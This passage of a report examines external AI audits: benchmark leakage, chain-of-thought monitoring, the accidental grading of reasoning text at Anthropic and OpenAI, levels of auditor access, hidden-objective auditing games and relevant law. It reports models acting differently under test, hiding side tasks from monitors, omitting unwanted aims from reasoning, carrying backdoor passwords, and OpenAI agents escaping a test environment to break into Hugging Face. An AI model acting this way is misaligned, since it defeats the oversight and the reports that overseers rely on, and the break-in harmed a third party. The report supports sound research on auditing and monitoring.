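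Private questions can also reach a developer during testing, because a tester who uses a model over the internet sends every question to the developer's servers. TecnoAndroid's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash sotto accusa* reports an unproven accusation of this kind. In October 2026 a pseudonymous user suggested that the Chinese company MiniMax had collected questions from one of Artificial Analysis's tests and trained its next model on them. Only about 600 of the test's 6,000 questions were public. The user edited a public question to change its correct answer, and reported that only MiniMax's new model still gave the old one. Since the model could have learned that question from public data, the experiment does not show that anyone collected private ones. MiniMax's server logs and training data might show whether it did.

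A test can also lose its value even if none of its questions entered the training data. In its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says developers who repeatedly adjust training until a model does well on a test may fit the model only to that kind of test. The model would then do misleadingly well on new questions in the same format too. To guard against this, Anthropic says it does not use its outer checks, such as audits and monitoring of models in use, to develop fixes. An outsider would need the developer's account of how it used each test to know whether this happened.

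Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, and OpenAI notes that this has already affected the results of alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend. New questions don't help if models can still recognise them as tests. A sample of new questions would also almost certainly miss rare behaviours, such as the response to a secret password.

### Reasoning text that affected the reward

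Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A person or program that reads this text for signs of misbehaviour is called a monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that, in almost every setting it studied, reading the chain of thought was considerably more effective than reading only the model's actions and answers.

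What a monitor can conclude from a model's reasoning text depends on how the model learned to write it. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has an aim its developers did not want. Suppose also that a model with such an aim would mention it in its reasoning text at some point in a long series of tests with probability 0.9, and that a model without one never would. Finding no mention then lowers the tester's estimate from 10% to about 1%. But if reinforcement learning gave lower rewards for such remarks, the model may have learned to leave them out. If the probability of a mention is only 0.3, finding none lowers the estimate only to about 7%, even though the tester may read the same text in both cases.

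For this reason, some developers try to keep reasoning text out of reward calculations. According to Anthropic, a technical error gave the reward code access to this text in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating computers through a graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

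The company says it doesn't know whether the error significantly changed the model's reasoning, but that it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In one of the company's tests, a model tries to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long reasoning texts, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The graded text or the model's greater capability could explain the rise, and the figure alone isn't enough to determine which.

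OpenAI later reported a similar problem. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw a draft of the report before publication and examines the problem in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. In some reinforcement learning runs, the graders, which are language models whose scores help set the reward, could read the reasoning text of the models they were scoring. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes.

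OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, its term for how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour. Graders gave similar scores whether or not they saw the reasoning text, and the models' monitorability scores stayed roughly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the monitorability score unaffected.

Redwood Research mostly agrees with this analysis, and its reviewer estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the concern the disclosure would otherwise have raised. Graders that could not see the text also disagreed with one another when their instructions differed slightly, so the comparison could have missed an effect on 1% of scores. The reviewer guesses that the whole run may have used ten trillion tokens, in which case 1% of 1.5% would still be 1.5 billion tokens of training. The reviewer tentatively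 gives a probability of about 3% that the training taught the models to stop mentioning worrying things such as unwanted aims.

### Why the weights did not reveal it

OpenAI discovered its cases by building a program that detects when reasoning text has entered the grading, and running it on the records of past training runs. People who had only read the models' outputs had reached the wrong conclusion. Redwood Research's earlier essay, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping reasoning text out of the grading, noting that its models seemed quite willing to describe their intention to misbehave.

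With the right records, the check can take little work. The essay suggests inspecting 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that all 100 examples look normal is about one in 4,000. An earlier error in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01% of episodes, so 100 random examples would have had less than a 1% chance of catching it. Redwood Research points out that those episodes came near the end of training, when they may have had disproportionate influence, so inspectors should look at that stage separately.

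A tester without these records can still examine how well the present model's reasoning text reflects its behaviour. In some of OpenAI's monitorability tests, for example, experimenters add a hint to a question, confirm that it changed the answer, and check whether a monitor can tell from the text that it did. Like a fresh test, this measures the monitor's reliability on the finished model, whatever happened in training. But it works only for behaviour that experimenters know how to produce. OpenAI acknowledges that each test covers a single aspect of reasoning and that many properties remain untested. Measuring how often a model would mention an unwanted aim requires a comparable model that is known to have one.

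We can know that graders saw a model's reasoning text during training without knowing how much this changed the model. OpenAI tested the effect in several experiments, and all but one graded more reasoning texts than were graded in training any of the affected released models. The properties it measured did not change substantially. Redwood Research accepts this for properties such as how confident the text sounds, but suspects that rare remarks about unwanted aims may respond to training at a different speed.

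Outsiders also have to decide how far to trust the company that holds the records. Redwood Research finds OpenAI's argument reasonable assuming the missing details support it, but not at all convincing assuming the company chose its evidence to persuade. One of the missing details is the scale of the reinforcement learning, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons.

The relevant history can include the training of earlier models. Anthropic says that early in training Mythos Preview learned from reasoning transcripts of previous Claude models, which had themselves learned from earlier ones. A habit of leaving things out of the reasoning could pass from one model to the next, even if the reward code never received the later model's reasoning. A tester deciding how far to trust a model's reasoning text may therefore need to know how that model's predecessors were trained.

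## Weights-only access against access to training data and logs in external audits

An outside auditor can read a developer's training records only if the developer agrees or the law requires the developer to share them. Until recently, developers let most auditors do little more than send questions to a model.

### Four kinds of access

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, distinguish four kinds of access. The last column of the table gives examples of what each allows.

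| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to the auditor's questions | Score tests, search for bad behaviour by trial |
| Grey-box | Also some of the reasoning text, output probabilities or internal signals | Measure how strongly the model expects a given text, read its reasoning |
| White-box | Also the weights, the architecture and all internal signals | Compute gradients, switch off features, train probes |
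| Outside-the-box | Training data and details, code, logs, internal documents, special versions of the model | Search the data, check what the reward code received, replay part of the run |

Access to a model's output probabilities can greatly reduce the number of runs an auditor needs. If a model gives a particular answer once in 10,000 tries, an auditor who can only sample needs about 30,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it. An auditor with output probabilities can calculate the chance of that exact answer in a single run.

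White-box access includes everything in the two levels above it, but outside-the-box access is separate, so an auditor may have either the weights or the training data without the other. In this report, weights-only access means white-box access without any outside-the-box access.

Terms for auditor access are not standard. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats access to the model, information about training, and time as separate questions. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) counts training data as part of white-box access. A claim that an auditor had "white-box access" therefore does not establish whether the auditor saw any of the training record.

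Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the difference with an invented case. A financial firm uses another company's AI assistant, which begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. Possible causes include poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted entry in the documents the assistant consults, and a hidden instruction in its input. The firm has the assistant's logs and can trace which documents it read. The model's developer has the weights and the training data, so it can test whether the fine-tuning data caused the behaviour. A regulator who sees only inputs and outputs has to experiment on a substitute model and can reach only a tentative conclusion. Someone with only the weights might establish that the model favours the product, but could not tell from this who had put the preference there.

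### What auditors have received

According to Brundage and colleagues, as of December 2025 outside evaluators rarely if ever received training data, internal signals or even basic documents about training, and most had the same access as ordinary users. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside testers, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes grey-box access as typical for trusted outside auditors, which is more access than Brundage and colleagues found.

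Access widened during 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got access to several companies' most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI, and each decided which of this information METR could publish.

In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the limits on the only outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators had to establish what the agents had done, and testing the model could not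 have settled this without a record of the events.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that these evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise. Six companies also signed a White House document in which they voluntarily pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

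Anthropic began carrying out its promise in October. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model architecture. The exclusions do not include training data, and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers it necessary for evaluators to have information about how models were trained. It is too early to know how much of the training record METR will read. Anthropic's other evaluators have narrower access. SecureBio, a biological-risk nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

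On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

The companies and evaluators also disagreed about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that in early October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. Under the October agreement, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, but readers outside the company can't see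 the removed evidence and must rely on METR's judgment.

### Four teams and a planted objective

The best-known experiment on audit access is the auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The experimenters first trained a language model on documents describing flaws in reward models, such as giving high scores to some undesirable habits. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited flaws that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it seemed to have acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models.

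Four teams who did not know the model had a hidden objective investigated it for worrying behaviour and its cause. The three teams with the weights and the training data all found the objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only query the model and had no training data, did not find the objective.

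The result is weak evidence that training records reduce the search an auditor has to do. Even if access made no difference, a single failure among four teams would fall on the team with the least access one time in four. Teams also differ in skill and luck. If access did cause the difference, the game still doesn't show how much the weights and the data each contributed, because the three successful teams had both. Separating the two would require at least one team with only the weights and another with the data and ordinary use of the model.

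The planted objective may also have been unusually easy to find in the training data. The experimenters taught the model about the flaws through documents, so a search could find text describing them. An unwanted objective that arose from thousands of slightly mistaken rewards might not be described in any document.

### Later experiments

*AuditBench* (2026) adds 56 language models that each have a hidden behaviour. An AI agent investigates them with different sets of tools. Tools for examining a model's internal signals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, particularly ones that used other models to generate varied questions. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the agent when it had to decide how to use them, so the value of more access depends on whether the auditor can use it well.

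The hidden behaviours were easier to find when the models had learned them from synthetic documents than from demonstrations. Training the models not to confess made the audits harder still. An auditor who finds nothing can therefore draw a firmer conclusion if the training record shows how the model learned its behaviour. The study compared tools for questioning and inspecting a model, so it doesn't measure how much access to the training data would have helped.

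Goyal and colleagues varied the auditor's access to the model's internal layers, the number of queries, and the size of the probe (a small network that performs the audit) to measure how far one of these resources can replace another. They call the number of queries "data", but none of their auditors saw the target model's training data.

In one task, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Larger probes reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, while access to internal layers reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, and averaging more of them gives a better estimate.

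Another task tested whether the auditor could detect when a dishonest developer returned the model's response to a different input. With only yes-or-no predictions, the probe did no better than chance, however many queries it had. Its probability of ranking a random false response above a random honest one was 0.50. Access to the raw score behind each prediction raised this probability by 0.08 on average, and access to the internal layers raised it by about another 0.11.

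The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. With 3,000 transcripts and no internal signals, the probe averaged 0.90. With the signals of one layer, it averaged 0.92 on 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. One layer's signals therefore helped more than thirty times as many transcripts, and deeper layers added almost nothing. But the probes were trained on models instructed to lie, and with full access and the most transcripts, their average score fell from 0.99 on that kind of lie to 0.67 on other kinds. More access sometimes made this drop worse.

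These experiments show that what an auditor needs depends on the question, and that extra queries can sometimes make up for missing access. The scores are lower limits, since a better probe might score higher with the same resources. Goyal and colleagues propose extending their method to training data, weights and logs, which would test bounded screening off directly.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes a setting in which an auditor naturally has access to both the model and its fine-tuning data. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and as few as ten malicious examples mixed with harmless ones can make the model answer dangerous questions. The proposed auditing agent reads the customer's dataset and questions the model before and after fine-tuning. If the dataset has 10,000 harmless examples and ten malicious ones, a person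 who reads 100 at random has about a 10% chance of seeing a malicious one, but a program can read them all.

### What the records add

The training record can answer questions about the past itself, as well as saving searches, as it did with the password and the suppressed documents. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers should be able to support about models that might work against them, including that training did not reward such behaviour. Tests of the finished model can show that it behaves well in the cases tested, but they can't show which behaviours the reward code favoured.

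Whether training rewarded bad behaviour matters even to an auditor who cares only about the model's future behaviour, because evidence that it did raises the probability of such behaviour in situations the auditor cannot test. It also matters for the next model, which the developer may train with the same reward code.

Apollo Research therefore proposes that outside experts should examine whole training runs, including intermediate checkpoints, datasets, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. It intends to offer such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, though the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face break-in happened well before any public release, so a test of the final model would have come too late. Preventing the break-in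 would have required access to earlier models, whatever the records contained.

### Why auditors cannot rely on records alone

A training record may be unintentionally wrong. For example, Marin's training run used an older copy of the data that contained leaked mathematics questions, which an auditor who had read only the code would have missed. Code and plans describe what the developers intended, but an auditor with the weights can run the model and see what it does.

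A developer could also leave out a dataset or invent a log, and auditors do not yet have a practical way to prove that a log is genuine. Brundage and colleagues account for this in a scale of four assurance levels. At the lowest level, which takes a few weeks or months, auditors query the model, accept the company's statements about training largely on trust, and can't detect deliberate concealment. At the next level, they also see samples of the logs and part of the training data, which lets them catch carelessness but not a long-running deception or a secret training run. Only at the third level do they get full access to the training data, along with cryptographic evidence of where logs came from. Brundage and colleagues thought this level might be feasible in early 2027 if companies invested heavily.

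A false record does less harm when the auditor can test it on the model. If a log falsely says that a certain password makes the model misbehave, the auditor can enter the password and see that nothing happens, which wastes one run. An omission is more serious, because the auditor doesn't know what to test. The auditor usually can't run any test that would expose a false answer to a question about the past, such as whether graders could read the model's reasoning. The order of the training data is a partial exception, because Kuditipudi and colleagues could check an order file against a model's probabilities.

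Auditors also need to check that the weights they receive are the ones in use, because a company could give its customers a different model or change the model after the audit. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes switch to a weaker model without telling users when their servers are overloaded. They expect auditors at the second level to develop a statistical signature of the audited model and check the model in use against it.

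Size also limits how much of the training data an auditor can examine. A training set of 15 trillion tokens is too large for any team of people to read, and having a language model read it once would cost $1.5 million at an assumed ten cents per million tokens. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an entire audit at their second level costs $1 million or more. A keyword search is much cheaper, but the auditor has to know what words to look for. Logs of rewards or fine-tuning data are usually much smaller and often more relevant to a specific question.

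Developers also have legitimate reasons to keep training data and logs private. Training data can contain personal information, and the choice of data is commercially valuable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists training information among the things the company won't publish for commercial reasons. Charnock and colleagues add that someone who reviews several companies could unintentionally carry what they learned from one to another. Access to the model is also risky, because output probabilities can reveal details of its architecture.

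Other industries handle such risks with monitored computers, reading rooms on company premises, and small teams who see confidential material but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar arrangements for AI. These measures limit leaks, but auditors still have to explain their conclusions to people who have not seen the data.

### What the law allows

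Regulators have the strongest access rights. Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation on training and testing, provide it to the authorities on request, and publish a summary of the training content. Annex XI requires the documentation to cover the type and origin of the training data, how the developer obtained and selected the data, and the computation used. Article 91 lets the European Commission request this documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance.

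Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model if the documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code. Developers who refuse risk a fine. The Act doesn't guarantee access to a general-purpose model's complete training data, although the Commission's power to request further information might extend that far. For high-risk systems, such as certain hiring software, Article 74 explicitly lets market surveillance authorities see the training, validation and testing datasets once the rules for those systems apply.

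These powers belong to public authorities and the experts they appoint. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to giving private auditors a right of access. Companies that sign it agree to independent external evaluations of their riskiest models, with exceptions such as when they cannot find a qualified evaluator. They must give evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues suggest three interpretations of "appropriate", ranging from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. Signing is voluntary, and Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

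California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. If they remove confidential information from a published document, they must keep the full version for five years. The law gives outside auditors no right to see weights, data or logs. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger the law's reporting duty, because the definition of a critical incident is narrow and covers model behaviour outside evaluations. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. An auditor can learn from this which kinds of source a developer used, but not whether the data included a particular document.

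New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The information it provides therefore also comes mainly from the developers themselves. New York City's Local Law 144 already requires an independent audit of AI software that helps employers choose staff. The audit compares selection rates between groups, which an auditor can calculate from the results alone, without the weights or the training data. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would introduce national audit requirements for frontier developers.

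### Choosing the evidence for a question

In the table, "in principle" refers to what an observer could determine with unlimited computation, the final weights, and the program that runs them. A limited auditor has the same weights but only an ordinary amount of computation. The last column gives the smallest record likely to answer the question, assuming the record is genuine and complete.

| Audit question | Do the weights settle it in principle? | Can a limited auditor extract the answer? | Cheapest record that would answer it |
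|---|---|---|---|
| What does the model do with this input? | Yes, up to chance in sampling | Yes, by running it | None needed |
| Does a secret password make it misbehave? | Yes | Often not, if the password is long | The training examples that contain the password |
| Does it pursue an aim its developers did not intend? | Yes, as far as the aim affects its behaviour | Sometimes | Fine-tuning data and samples of rewarded episodes, as clues to test on the model |
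| How quickly would it relearn a suppressed subject? | Yes, given the new training set-up | Yes, if the auditor knows the subject | The list of suppressed subjects, to choose what to test |
| Was this document in the training data? | Not always | Rarely, except for random strings and long passages the model can recite | A searchable index of the training data |
| Did test questions leak into training? | Not always | Sometimes, if the model recites them | The same index, searched for the questions |
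| Could the graders read the model's reasoning? | Usually not | No | A random sample of what the reward code received |
| Did the developer train other models in secret? | No | No | A complete account of the computing time used |
| Did the developer follow its own release rules? | No | No | The test results and the record of the release decision |
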